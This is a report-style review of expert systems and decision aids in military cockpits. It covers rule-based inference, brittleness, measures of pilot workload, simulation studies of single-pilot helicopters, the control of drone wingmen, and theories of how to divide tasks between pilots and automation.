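# Expert systems in military cockpits: pilot workload and the turn to automated decision aids

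## What an expert system is and what a military pilot has to do

An expert system is a computer program that applies specialists' knowledge, usually written as if-then rules, to reach conclusions or give advice. Early ones worked out the structure of chemical compounds, diagnosed infections and picked drilling sites. From the early 1980s, air forces paid for cockpit versions meant to check the aircraft and its surroundings, advise the pilot and take over some tasks. They argued that there were now too many sensors, displays and threats for one person to monitor and respond to in time. To judge whether the programs helped, readers need to know how they reach conclusions and what a combat pilot is doing when the advice arrives.

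### Rules, facts and an inference engine

Gevarter (1982) reports in *An Overview of Expert Systems* that AI researchers of the 1970s found that general search methods worked on games and toy problems but not on real ones, where the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Knowledge of the particular field reduced the search. In one of Gevarter's examples, about 30 well-chosen rules give expert play in the chess ending of king and knight against king and rook, which has roughly two million configurations.

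An expert system stores that knowledge, the facts and rules of thumb of the field, in a separate knowledge base. A working memory holds the facts of the case at hand. The inference engine, a general procedure, matches the rules against those facts and works out what follows. In most programs of the time, knowledge and procedure were mixed, so changing one meant rewriting the other. In an expert system, a programmer could ideally add or delete a rule without changing anything else. Doctors typed the facts into the medical systems, but Durkin (1990), in *Application of Expert Systems in the Sciences*, points out that working memory can also take facts from sensors. A cockpit system depends on this because a pilot has no time to type.

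Knowledge engineers typically interviewed specialists for weeks or months to produce a few hundred rules. This often went badly, because skilled people can't always explain what they do. Marsh (1986), in *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems*, describes a year-long Army trial of a battlefield-analysis program by the research company MITRE. MITRE's staff gave up on capturing the knowledge of some lower-ranking soldiers, who did the job better than their officers but could not explain how. Westinghouse had more success. Martin (1986), in *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, writes that the company's first expert system for an overhaul workshop was poor. The developers then discovered that nearly every test technician carried a notebook of tips, and they put the tips into a revised version.

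### An invented example: the generator fails

Take a single-engine jet with one main generator and a battery in reserve. The rules and numbers here are invented.

1. If the main electrical supply has stayed below 25 volts for five seconds and the engine is running, then the generator has failed.
2. If the generator has failed, then the battery is the only source of power.
3. If the battery is the only source of power and the electrical load is above 40 amps, then advise the pilot to switch off non-essential equipment.
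4. If the battery is the only source of power and it will run out before the aircraft can reach home, then advise the pilot to land at the nearest suitable airfield.

Suppose the voltage drops to 23 and stays there, the engine is running, the load is 90 amps and home is an hour away. On the first pass through the rules, the inference engine finds that only rule 1 applies, and it adds "the generator has failed" to working memory. That fact makes rule 2 apply on the second pass, and the result of rule 2 makes rules 3 and 4 apply on the third. A fourth pass adds nothing, so the process stops. A battery that holds 30 ampere-hours lasts 20 minutes at 90 amps, or 45 minutes if the pilot cuts the load to 40 at once. Either way it would run out before the pilot got home, so the advice to land stands.

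Linking rules in this way is called rule chaining, and going from facts to conclusions is forward chaining. In backward chaining, the engine starts with a possible conclusion, such as "land at the nearest airfield", looks for a rule that would establish it, then for the facts that rule needs, and so on down to the voltage reading. In both cases the program keeps a record of the chain, so it can show the pilot which rules led to the advice.

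Martin thought pilots would insist on such explanations and expected designers to prefer backward chaining, because it supplies them most directly and because a forward-chaining program's questions can seem disconnected. NASA's engineers mostly chose forward chaining. The flight status monitor in Duke and Regenie's *Description of an Experimental Expert System Flight Status Monitor* (1985) was for research aircraft whose flight controls report 66 failure signals and 30 status signals, 40 times a second. The monitor could not get data at that rate by questioning a person, so most of it chained forward. One sample rule gives ejection as the procedure if the primary flight control system and the backup have both failed. Duke and Regenie used backward chaining only to test, in order of priority, what the damaged system could still do.

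The developers worried about running time, which grew roughly exponentially with the number of if-then rules applied. They split the knowledge base into smaller ones and replaced rules with simple lists where they could. Other developers had the same problem. Marsh describes a prototype aid for F-16 pilots, built by the Ohio company Systran, that detected an engine failure immediately but took 30 seconds to recommend the nearest airport. An aircraft gliding at 240 knots covers two nautical miles in that time. Small, well-defined jobs were easier. In the simulations reported in *Perspectives on the use of rule-based control*, a microprocessor carried out aircraft emergency procedures, written largely as rules, in real time.

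### Brittleness, and how far the technology had got

The four invented rules can also give wrong advice, which is a worse fault than slowness. If the wire to the voltage sensor breaks and the reading drops to zero, Rule 1 applies, the chain runs as before, and the system advises a pilot with a working generator to switch off equipment and land. A person might notice that the displays had not dimmed. A knowledge engineer can write a rule to check for that, but only after somebody has thought of the broken wire.

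This sudden failure in situations that the designers did not foresee is called brittleness. Marsh quotes Mike McCown of the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, who called inflexibility the main shortcoming of such systems. They fail on any input that the knowledge base does not explicitly represent, even if it closely resembles one that is represented. The pilot may get no hint that anything is wrong. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observe in *Expert Systems* that the rules often do not state where they stop being valid.

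Adding more rules is the obvious solution, and it can work. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to check and complete computer orders, grew from about 700 rules to 3,500 over more than 50 person-years, and Bobrow and his co-authors judged its upkeep well worth the high cost. When XCON made mistakes, deliveries were delayed, but the company could collect the mistakes, assign someone to each kind and correct the program afterwards. There is much less room to learn this way in a cockpit. Large rule bases are also hard to correct. Martin cites a former RAND research director's view that a new rule nearly always requires changes to some of the old ones, with no obvious way of knowing which.

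Few expert systems of any kind had got as far as XCON. Martin tallied a 1985 catalogue of 179 of them and found nine on sale, or 5 per cent. Another 52 per cent were research prototypes, 30 per cent were demonstration prototypes, and about 7 per cent were field prototypes. The catalogue was incomplete, so these proportions are rough, but military customers had the same impression. Marsh quotes an Army general as saying of AI in late 1985, "It hasn't done anything for us yet." Since then, models that learn from data have replaced hand-written rules in much of AI.

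### Four kinds of cockpit automation

An expert system in a cockpit joins a good deal of automation that is already there, and the kinds are easy to confuse.

Stability augmentation is part of the flight controls and gives the pilot no advice. Sensors measure how fast the aircraft is pitching, rolling and yawing, and a computer moves the control surfaces many times a second to damp out motion the pilot did not command. Duke and Regenie note that advanced high-performance aircraft are often substantially unstable and need this help all the time. The pilot of such an aircraft cannot do this work by hand.

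An autopilot holds a heading, height or route that the pilot has chosen, and the pilot can disconnect it. Bobrow and his co-authors use it as their example of high performance without any explicit store of knowledge. It may fly very accurately, but it contains no rules that anyone could inspect, and it does not assess whether the route is sensible.

A warning system compares a measurement with a limit and lights a lamp or sounds a tone, but people have to work out what the warning means. On NASA's HiMAT research aircraft, an engineer on the ground had to monitor more than 100 lights, determine the state of the flight controls from them and recommend what to do. In *A Flight Expert System (FLES) For On-Board Fault Monitoring And Diagnosis*, Ali, Scharnhorst and colleagues (1986) argued that more alerts meant more to memorise, more workload and more errors. As a remedy, they proposed an expert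 system that would diagnose the fault.

Their program is a decision aid, a system that assesses a situation or recommends an action but leaves the decision to a person. When the generator in the invented example fails, a warning system lights a lamp marked GEN. A decision aid shows that the generator has failed and that the battery will last 20 minutes, and it recommends what to switch off and where to land. The pilot may know that the nearest airfield is under attack and ignore the advice to land there.

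"Expert system" describes how a program works and "decision aid" describes its role in the cockpit, so a program can be one without being the other. Duke and Regenie describe five levels of monitoring for flight controls: lights alone, some logical combining of signals, automatic interpretation, recommended action with reasons, and a system that reconfigures the controls by itself. The same rules might serve at the fourth and fifth levels, but at the fifth the system acts instead of advising the pilot. Developers considered both roles from early on. Texas Instruments built a program for emergencies such as generator failure, loss of the canopy and smoke in the cockpit, and Marsh calls it the forerunner of a system that would display recommendations and also take control if the pilot was incapacitated.

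### The single-seat pilot's job

In a single-seat combat aircraft one person does all of the following, often within the same minute.

A military pilot has to fly the aircraft, which at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute and reaches a ridge two miles ahead in 15 seconds. The pilot also navigates, keeping to a route, reaching the target at a set time and saving enough fuel to return. Managing the sensors involves deciding where to point the radar, which mode to use and whether two contacts are really one aircraft. To use a weapon, the pilot must select and arm it, be sure of the target and get into a position from which the weapon can reach it. To defend the aircraft, the pilot interprets the radar warning receiver, uses jamming and decoys, and manoeuvres. Meanwhile, the pilot talks to a wingman and to controllers, and monitors fuel, engine, hydraulics and electrical power.

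These jobs interfere with each other. A hard turn to escape a missile burns fuel, upsets the timing of the attack and can take the radar off the target. Larger crews divide the work. One developer told Marsh that an electronic warfare officer normally manages the defensive equipment, and that an expert system was built to do this because a single-seat fighter has no such officer.

Martin described the change in the pilot's job as a shift from controlling an airframe to managing complex systems. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane* (1984) reported the Air Force's position that its automation would enhance the pilot's responsibilities, not diminish them. Martin expected the first useful cockpit expert systems to handle mission planning and replanning, navigation, fault diagnosis and threats. The Pilot's Associate, a Pentagon programme for a cooperating set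 of such systems, aimed to handle largely the same tasks.

### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a pilot relative to the pilot's capacity at that moment. Researchers have never agreed on one definition, and *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature* quotes several. One defines workload as the ratio of the effort a person gives to the most they can give, so it can never exceed one. Hart and Staveland (1988), in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, instead defined it as the cost to a person of reaching a given level of performance. Under both definitions, workload depends on the pilot as well as the task. A new pilot may have to work much harder than an experienced one to fly the same approach equally well.

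Hart and Staveland's questionnaire, NASA-TLX, is now the usual way of asking about that cost. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) calls it the de facto method, in hospitals and control rooms as well as cockpits. After a task, or during it, the pilot rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The pilot also goes through the 15 possible pairs of these scales and picks, from each pair, the one that matters more to his or her own idea of workload. The number of times a scale wins, from nought to five, is its weight, and the overall score is

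(weight 1 × rating 1 + … + weight 6 × rating 6) ÷ 15.

A pilot who picks mental demand every time and rates it 80 out of 100 adds 5 × 80 ÷ 15, or about 27 points, to the total. The weights are meant to account for people meaning different things by "workload", though it is not clear that they improve the score. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies, of which 29 compared the weighted score with a plain sum or average. The unweighted score was more sensitive in some of these, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest.

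The larger difficulty in testing a cockpit aid is that the scale has no agreed "redline", a score above which workload is too high. If pilots' scores fall from 70 to 55 when they use an expert system, they found the task easier with it, but the scores do not show whether they were near overload without it.

Situation awareness is the pilot's understanding of what is happening around the aircraft, what it means and what will happen next. Hart considers the term as loosely defined as workload. Studies that measured both have found that they rise together, move in opposite directions or are unrelated, and one researcher has suggested that situation awareness is only a consequence of workload. The distinction still seems worth keeping for decision aids, because a pilot who follows the advice to land without reading the reasons has less to do but may not know that the radio will go dead in 20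 minutes.

Giving people less to do does not always lower the workload score, either. Hart cites research on vigilance tasks, in which people do little except watch for rare events. These tasks can have an extremely high workload because they are so boring.

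## Measurements of cockpit complexity and pilot workload

In the 1986 Air Force review, Martin argued that better sensors, displays and electronics, combined with more demanding missions, had given pilots more information than they could handle, and that the problem would probably get worse. As evidence, Martin cited the number of controls and displays in cockpits, which seemed to have grown exponentially over the years. This shows that equipment increased, but not that pilots were overloaded, because workload also depends on what a pilot must do with the equipment and how quickly.

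### Counts of controls and displays

Cockpit specialists from seven NATO countries plotted the approximate number of controls per crew member for six combat aircraft in *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Working Group 21 on Glass Cockpit Operational Effectiveness* (1996), a report by AGARD, then NATO's advisory group for aerospace research. The SE5A of the First World War and the Mustang of the Second had fewer than 100 controls each. The two-seat Phantom and F-111 had about 200 per person, the F-15 Eagle about 300 and the F/A-18 Hornet about 400.

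Six aircraft are too few to distinguish exponential from linear growth, but the increase is large either way. Part of it comes from AGARD's specialists counting controls per crew member. If each of the two people in a Phantom had about 200 controls, together they had about as many as the Hornet's pilot had alone, so some of the growth per person came from reducing the crew from two to one.

The number of single-purpose displays, such as dials and gauges, rose for decades until the panel was full. Designers then replaced many of them with multi-function displays, screens that can show a radar picture, a map or an engine page when the pilot selects it. AGARD judged that these "glass cockpits" effectively halted the growth in single-purpose displays, and the Hornet had fewer of them than the Eagle.

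A single screen can replace ten dials and show much more than they did. In *Army Pilot Ergonomics*, Major General Story Stevens, who ran the US Army's aviation research and development, and Irving Statler, who directed one of its laboratories, counted more than 675 acronyms that could appear on the Hornet's three screens, 177 symbols in any of four sizes, and 40 display formats (Stevens and Statler, 1982). The head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the windscreen, had 22 configurations. The cockpit also had 73 warning and advisory messages and 59 indicator lights. The throttle had eight switches, most with more than one function, and the stick had seven.

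No pilot faces all 675 acronyms at once, so the list is better evidence of how much a pilot has to learn than of workload at any one moment. Stevens and Statler's description of reading a multi-function display is more relevant to workload. A pilot using a dial decides what information is needed and looks at it, but a pilot using a screen must also remember which codes or switches bring up the right page, and then operate them. These extra steps may come when the pilot is busiest.

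They give another example in which a simpler-looking cockpit might have been harder to use. For an Army study, researchers asked helicopter pilots which instruments they often monitored, and recommended removing the rotor-speed dial. A digital readout, two arrows, three lights and a written message replaced it, which would count as an improvement if complexity were measured by the number of dials.

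AGARD's specialists thought that workload on typical missions was generally higher in glass cockpits than in older ones. They added that the newer aircraft flew missions that crews with older cockpits could not have attempted. Counts cannot separate the effects of the cockpit from those of the mission, which requires examining the tasks and the time allowed for them.

### Time required and time available

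Task-timeline analysis is a simple way to do this. An analyst breaks part of a mission into tasks, estimates how long each takes, and calculates

workload = time required ÷ time available.

When the ratio of time required to time available exceeds 1, the pilot cannot finish all the tasks one after another. Specialists at a NATO workshop in 1985 described a version of this measure for single-seat aircraft in AGARD's *Impact of Future Developments in Electronic Technology on Cockpit Engineering*. They set aside a share of the pilot's time for controlling the flight path, then added up the times for all the tasks and for switching between them. They also divided a typical attack by an air-defence fighter into 42 tasks, of which 16 concerned weapons, 11 the flight path, 10 communications and command, 3 threats and 2 the aircraft's own systems.

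Suppose a pilot's radar shows a new contact 40 km away and the two aircraft are closing at 1,000 metres a second. They will meet in 40 seconds. This situation is invented, as are the times in the table except the first and last, which come from the NATO workshop.

| Task | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the contact while busy with something else | 5 |
| Lock the radar onto it | 3 |
| Find out whether it is hostile | 10 |
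| Tell the wingman | 4 |
| Decide whether to fire | 6 |
| Select and arm a missile | 3 |
| Steer into a firing position | 5 |
| Press the button when the firing cue appears | 0.15 |

The total is just over 36 seconds, which gives a workload of 0.9. If flying takes a quarter of the pilot's time, 30 seconds remain for the list and the workload is 1.2. If the pilot also has to fire ten seconds before the aircraft would meet, to give the missile time to reach its target, the available time falls to 22.5 seconds and the workload rises to 1.6.

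Reaction time in the strict sense accounts for only the last line. AGARD's workshop gave 0.15 seconds as the fastest possible human response, for an attentive person pressing a button after an unambiguous alert. A pilot who reacted instantly would therefore save only 0.15 seconds out of 36. A distracted person may need five seconds or more to notice an alert and begin to respond. Identifying the contact and deciding whether to fire take 16 seconds in the example. An aid that halved those 16 seconds would reduce the workload from 1.2 to 0.94, if the pilot did not have to use the saved time to check its answer.

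Reflexes do set the limit in some tasks. A person who needs 0.15 seconds for each response can make at most six or seven corrections a second, too few to replace a stability augmentation system. Small delays also matter close to the ground. Stevens and Statler describe an experiment prompted by helicopter displays that show altitude on the right, although the pilot controls it with the left hand. The mismatch slowed responses by 0.13 seconds, during which a helicopter at 60 knots travels about four metres.

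Neither problem calls for an expert system. A designer can move the altitude symbol to the other side. The case for decision aids depends on the slower limits, attention and decision-making. The NATO workshop noted that some weapons could find and shoot down an aircraft in 20 seconds or less. A distracted pilot could lose a quarter of that time before starting to respond. The specialists suggested that future pilots might have to authorise decoys and jamming in advance, so that the aircraft could use them without a further command.

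Adding up task times is a less reliable way to measure workload than it appears. Hart, Hartzell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Approach to Rotorcraft Human Factors Research*, objected that task and timeline analyses describe a fixed sequence of events for one particular aircraft, with no interaction between tasks. People can do some tasks at once but not others. In Stevens and Statler's example, a driver can follow a conversation, but nobody can listen to one conversation while typing another. Adding up task times therefore overstates the workload when tasks combine easily, and may understate it when they interfere. Pilots also skip tasks when they are short of time. A ratio of 1.2 between time required and time available shows that a pilot cannot do everything, but the pilot may skip a call to the wingman and keep fighting.

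### One pilot or two: the SPACES simulations

In the 1980s the US Army was planning a family of light helicopters, the LHX, that a single pilot would fly and fight. The pilot would have to fly "nap-of-the-earth", a few feet above the ground and close to obstacles, to hide from enemy air defences. Army researchers tested single-pilot operation in two simulations at NASA's Ames Research Center, called SPACES (Single-Pilot Advanced Cockpit Engineering Simulation). *Advanced Helicopter Cockpit and Control Configurations for Helicopter Combat Mission Tasks* (Haworth, Atencio and colleagues, 1987) reports the results.

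Army test pilots sat in a cockpit on a large moving platform, with a head-up display, a moving map and a touchscreen. In a mission lasting about 20 minutes, they flew a low route past enemy air defences, hovered to send a report, attacked a ground target and then fought an enemy helicopter. In the two-pilot runs, the test pilot only flew, while an experienced Army aviator in the control room handled the other tasks. In the single-pilot runs, the test pilot also handled the radio network, navigation, avoiding and countering threats, choosing firing points, planning the attack, and selecting and firing weapons.

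The first simulation compared 20 combinations of automatic flight-control features, such as holding altitude or position. After each phase, the pilots rated the helicopter on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent handling) to 10 (uncontrollable). The researchers counted ratings below 3.5 as satisfactory. The pilots also filled in two workload scales.

In low-level flight, the single-pilot ratings were 2.2 points worse on average. Hart and colleagues note that only one of the 20 combinations was satisfactory for a pilot flying this phase alone. That combination held airspeed and altitude and coordinated turns. Altitude hold was especially useful because it freed the pilot's left hand for other tasks and gave some protection against hitting the ground when the pilot was not watching the altitude.

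But the speed-hold system spoiled pilots' aim in the ground attack, because it kept tilting the helicopter to maintain its speed over the ground. In the second simulation, the enemy's position did not appear on the map until the pilot was in its line of sight, so the pilot had to manoeuvre and aim quickly. Pilots preferred a system that changed attitude at a rate set by the stick and then held the new attitude. Haworth and colleagues concluded that a single-pilot helicopter needed flight controls that could change with the task. Much of the benefit in these trials came from automated flight controls of this sort, which contain no expert system.

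Scores on both workload scales were higher for the single pilot, and they differed significantly between phases only when the pilot was alone. The researchers explained that a second crew member evened out the peaks in workload. This finding is more useful than a difference in average workload, because a mission can go wrong during a brief peak.

The second person made much less difference once fighting began. In the ground attack, ratings with and without the second person differed by slightly more than half a point on the Cooper-Harper scale. The researchers suggested that this was because the pilot could not hand over all of the targeting, or because the displays let the pilot do it faster without someone talking. Fights between helicopters usually lasted less than 20 seconds after the pilot saw the target. With or without help, pilots concentrated on the target and ignored every other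 task, which timeline calculations do not account for.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The ratings came from the flying pilot, so the two-pilot scores leave out the effort of the person in the control room. Only a few pilots took part, as Hart and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had planned to let pilots give spoken commands but could not get the system working in time, which may have made the single pilot's job harder. But the simulated hover control was probably more accurate than any available at the time, which would have made the job easier. Haworth and colleagues wanted flight tests before anyone relied on the results.

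The Cooper-Harper scale may also miss part of the pilot's workload. Hart and colleagues found that handling ratings matched workload ratings less closely in phases where much of the load was mental. For example, a helicopter can be easy to control while its pilot struggles to keep track of six radio contacts.

The LHX became the RAH-66 Comanche, which the Army gave two seats. The SPACES results supported a two-seat design, but they do not show why the Army chose one.

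### A trial in which more equipment lowered workload

Stevens and Statler warned that advanced cockpits were more likely to increase workload than reduce it, because pilots would have more systems to manage and more decisions to make. A later Army simulation allows a more direct test. It supported the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an Army programme that also tested a full associate system with military crews. In *Subjective Measurement Assessment in a Full Mission Scout-Attack Helicopter Simulation*, Heers and Casper (1998) had four crews fly four combat scenarios with either a baseline set of mission equipment or an advanced set with additional equipment and longer sensor ranges. After each run, the pilots completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire and rated their own situation awareness.

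Adding the advanced equipment lowered the crews' ratings of their own workload and raised ratings of situation awareness.

Longer sensor range is a plausible reason for the improvement. In the invented example, a radar that detected the other aircraft at 60 km instead of 40 km would give the pilot 60 seconds. With a quarter of that time spent on flying, the same tasks would produce a workload of 0.8 instead of 1.2, with no task removed and no advice given. But the simulation changed the sensors and other equipment together, so it is impossible to tell from the results which of them helped.

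The sample was only four crews, and they almost certainly noticed which package was better. The situation awareness scores are also weaker evidence than they appear. Heers and Casper found that these scores were significantly related to three of the six workload scales, and pilots who feel less rushed may only feel better informed. Testing whether they were better informed would require asking them where the enemy was and comparing their answers with the simulator's record.

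The finding is compatible with AGARD's judgement that glass cockpits are busier. Heers and Casper compared equipment on the same scenarios, but in service, better-equipped aircraft get harder missions, which use up the crew's spare capacity. The specialists on AGARD's panel saw this across the cockpits they reviewed, where new technology made crews more effective but greater mission demands pushed them to the limit of their performance. A decision aid might therefore reduce the work in a given mission and still leave pilots as busy as before.

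### How much of the overload was chosen

If air forces load pilots up to the limit, then overload results partly from the air forces' own decisions as well as from the demands of modern war. The two most important decisions are how much equipment to install and how many people to put in the aircraft.

Stevens and Statler bluntly criticized their own side's approach to equipment. Designers tried to improve performance by adding more and more devices, and often considered only where in the cockpit to fit them. Stevens and Statler thought adding more information was fruitless if the pilot was already overloaded.

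Hart and colleagues named rising personnel costs as one reason to consider smaller crews. But they thought that pilots were already overloaded in critical phases of some missions and warned that cutting the crew to one would make this worse. In their account of the LHX, the lone pilot might have to do any of about 50 tasks during a critical four or five minutes near the front line, from avoiding obstacles to directing artillery by radio. The Army had proposed to give all of these tasks to one person.

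The Navy's F/A-18 Hornet raised the same issue. *Design and Flight Test of One-Man Operability in the F/A-18* describes it as capable of a greater variety of fighter and attack missions than any other single-seat aircraft ever produced. The paper explains how engineers made this workable, helped by software they could change fairly easily after test flights, but does not discuss whether one crew member or two would be better. A single-seat aircraft could therefore fly many kinds of missions, but it needed a great deal of automation to do so.

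The counterargument is that the enemy threat left little choice but to add equipment. Helicopter crews flew among the trees because radar-guided weapons would have detected them at higher altitudes, and many of the added devices detected or deceived those weapons. Without these devices, pilots would have been calmer, but more of them would probably have been killed.

Adding a second crew member doesn't fully solve the workload problem, either. In SPACES, the second crew member helped a great deal in low-level flight but very little in a 20-second fight, because there was hardly time to talk. A second crew member also doesn't make a bad interface easy to use. Stevens and Statler describe experiments with the navigation unit planned for the two-seat Apache helicopter. Copilots who had no other tasks while using the unit still made numerous errors, and pressed the same key several times in a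 row to get a response.

On this evidence, the overload was real but uneven. Removing a crew member explains much of it in low-level flight, where the work is long and varied and two people can share it, but less of it in the last seconds of an engagement, when the weapons set the pace. Air forces that bought expert systems therefore wanted them partly to replace a crew member they had chosen to fly without, and partly to provide help that no one on board could give.

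Stevens and Statler saw the appeal of such a replacement. They wrote that better displays and controls would not necessarily reduce the work of making decisions, and that only an "artificial copilot" that took over some functions could do so. They were not confident that it would, because they thought automation could greatly improve performance but did not generally reduce the demands on the operator.

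### Directing drone wingmen

The US Air Force is now adding another job for fighter pilots, who will command uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) that fly with them. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that the Air Force has ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It hopes to bring them into service around the end of the decade and to have at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to control them from the air.

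Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was already overwhelming operators. He said of the planned drones, "I think we risk drowning people in the data." He used a mobile phone as a comparison, since it is extremely complex inside but simple to use. He wanted the decisions that reach the pilot to be largely intuitive, and the Air Force to make its mistakes in simulators first.

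Cropsey gave no measurements, so the warning is an informed opinion rather than a finding. Industry also expects the pilot's job to grow. Sampson (2026), in *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen*, reports that BAE Systems is preparing for pilots to direct swarms of drones and that the company showed a prototype helmet display for this in July 2026. BAE has a product to sell, but its forecast matches the direction of Air Force planning.

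Pilot workload depends heavily on how many drones each pilot controls. Trevithick notes that the number is still unclear and that past proposals have ranged from three to eight per fighter. If each drone needed one six-second decision a minute, three would take up 18 seconds of every minute and eight would take up 48, leaving the pilot 12 seconds for everything else, including flying the fighter. If the drones could handle most situations themselves and each needed a decision only every four minutes, eight would take up an average of 12 seconds a minute, but the pilot would be relying on them to identify which situations need a human decision.

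## Theories of which tasks to give the machine

A pilot who relies on drones to identify the decisions that need a human has already handed over an important task. Researchers have argued since the early 1950s about which tasks people should hand over to machines. Much of the argument began in air traffic control and industrial plants, and cockpit designers drew on it.

### Dividing the work by ability

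In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues compared people with machines in a report on air traffic control. They thought people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, exercising judgement, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general conclusion), and storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part. They thought machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, doing many things at once, reasoning deductively (which includes calculation), and storing information briefly and then erasing it. The obvious way to use Fitts's list is to give each task to whichever does it better.

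This approach leads to some sensible assignments for a fighter, such as giving stability augmentation to the computer and leaving the pilot to judge whether a contact is hostile. McDaniel's 1988 paper *Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, from an Air Force medical research laboratory, calls much the same division the traditional design philosophy.

Fitts and his colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines", and computers have since taken over many of the tasks they thought people did better, including much pattern recognition. The American researcher Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that the comparison itself was a mistake. He thought people and machines complement each other, so a designer should ask how they can work together.

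The list also compares abilities one task at a time, while workload comes from having several tasks at once. Suppose a pilot sets radio frequencies correctly 99 times in 100 and a computer 98 times. The pilot identifies contacts correctly 95 times in 100 and the computer 70 times. Under Fitts's list, the pilot would do both tasks. But if the pilot has time for only one, the computer should set the radio, even though the pilot does it better. McDaniel accepted this reasoning and acknowledged that designers might have to automate even minor functions solely to keep the pilot's workload manageable.

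In 1983 Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied the operators of industrial plants, offered a different way to sort the work, by the kind of thinking it takes. Skill-based behaviour, such as holding position beside another aircraft, is practised and needs almost no conscious attention. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure, as a pilot does with the checklist for a failed generator. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no procedure fits and the pilot has to reason from an understanding of how the aircraft works and what the flight is for. This reasoning is slow and prone to error.

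In Rasmussen's terms, autopilots and stability augmentation work at the skill level, and if-then expert systems work at the rule level. Diagnosing a broken sensor wire that looks like a generator failure requires knowledge-based reasoning, which is beyond a program made of rules. Lenz and Onken (2000), in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions*, used the same levels to make this point about conventional automation in general. They thought it covered nearly all skill-based behaviour, some rule-based behaviour, and only planning calculations at the knowledge level. They wanted "cognitive automation" that would cover all three levels by interpreting the situation in light of the crew's goals, detecting errors and replanning.

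Rasmussen's levels help locate the gap, but they do not show that a program can fill it. A pilot might need knowledge-based reasoning to rank routes by risk. A computer that ranks them with a formula may still be following a fixed procedure, and it may fail when the formula leaves something out.

### Help that comes and goes

Fitts's division is fixed when the aircraft is designed. In 1976 the American engineer William Rouse proposed adaptive aiding, in which the computer takes over a task when the person needs help and gives it back afterwards. This is generally called adaptive automation. When Rouse first described the idea to pilots, in 1974 and 1975, some were cautious and some ridiculed it. By 1987 he found them "quite positive but still conservative".

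Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) made the case for adaptive automation in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, written for the US Navy. They argued that a pilot who controls a process at moderate workload, and hands it over only when workload peaks, stays involved and in practice. Fixed automation also has to suit an average pilot, so it takes over tasks that better pilots could have done themselves. Adaptive automation aims to keep workload near an optimum rather than simply minimise it. To do this, the computer must detect when the pilot needs help, and they described four ways it might do so.

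The simplest theory is critical-event logic. Before the flight, planners choose events that will trigger automation. For example, the computer could take over all defensive measures when the pilot begins a "pop-up" attack, flying in low and then climbing to release weapons. The Navy's Aegis air-defence system for ships already worked in a similar way. In one mode, it prepared a missile when an enemy aircraft reached a set range, but an operator still pressed the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, it did not wait for an operator. The designers kept the number of rules small so that the people who chose them could understand the consequences. This method's weakness is that it assumes the pilot is overloaded whenever the event occurs.

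A computer could instead measure workload during the flight. It would have to detect changes within seconds or minutes and identify which of the pilot's capacities was strained, since a pilot with too much to look at may still be able to listen. Parasuraman and colleagues thought researchers had made good progress on detecting changes but less on identifying the strained capacity. The most reliable measures also required giving people a second task and recording how well they did it, which is a problem in a cockpit where the pilot already has too many tasks.

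Physiological measures, such as heart rhythm and the brain's electrical responses, can be recorded continuously, even when a pilot is thinking hard and pressing nothing. But noise in the cockpit interferes with the recordings, each pilot needs a separate profile, and a change in heart rhythm may have several causes.

The last method is to model the pilot. The computer uses the current tasks and the pilot's actions to predict what the pilot intends and whether he or she can cope. This method needs no electrodes, but its predictions are only as good as the theory behind the model. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that designers might combine methods to offset their weaknesses.

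Even with a perfect measure of workload, the computer could keep taking a task and handing it back. Suppose managing the radar adds 0.2 to a pilot's workload, and the computer takes over the radar when workload reaches 1.0. Workload drops to 0.8. If the computer returns the radar whenever workload is below 0.9, it does so at once, workload goes back to 1.0, and the computer takes the radar again. To avoid this, it has to wait until workload without the radar falls below, say, 0.7. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that such rapid switching might harm performance. The pilot must also keep track of who is managing the radar, and if the computer needs permission before each change, it asks to take over when the pilot is busiest.

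In 1993, Reiner Onken set out two requirements that put the kinds of help in order. The assistant should first present the full flight situation and direct the crew's attention to the task that is objectively most urgent. If the crew understands the situation and is still overloaded, the assistant should automatically change the situation into one the crew can handle normally. For example, if a new missile site appeared while a transport crew was dealing with a change of destination, the assistant would first draw attention to the site. If the crew could not both avoid it and replan the flight, the assistant might work out a safe route for them to accept.

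It makes sense to try redirecting the crew's attention before taking tasks away, because this leaves the work and the practice with them. But it is hard to determine which task is "objectively" more urgent. Whether avoiding the missile site matters more than reaching the drop zone on time depends on how much risk the mission is worth, so the assistant needs that information. Lenz and Onken recognised that crews might reject a proposal because of something the designers had not considered, and they wanted the assistant to treat the crew's response as new information.

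They also claimed that cognitive automation was the only way to get more productivity from automation without losing safety. They cited recent airliner accidents and a sketch of how safety might change with complexity, which are weak evidence that it was the only way. CAMA, the assistant they built on the two requirements, provides better evidence because military pilots tried it.

### The hardest work and less practice at it

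In 1980 Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA examined airliner cockpits in *Flight-Deck Automation: Promises and Problems*. They accepted that automation had removed many kinds of error but argued that it had introduced new ones. Since engineers could now automate so much, the useful question was which functions they should automate, and when. They also worried that people who had been watching a machine would be worse at stepping in than people who had been doing the job.

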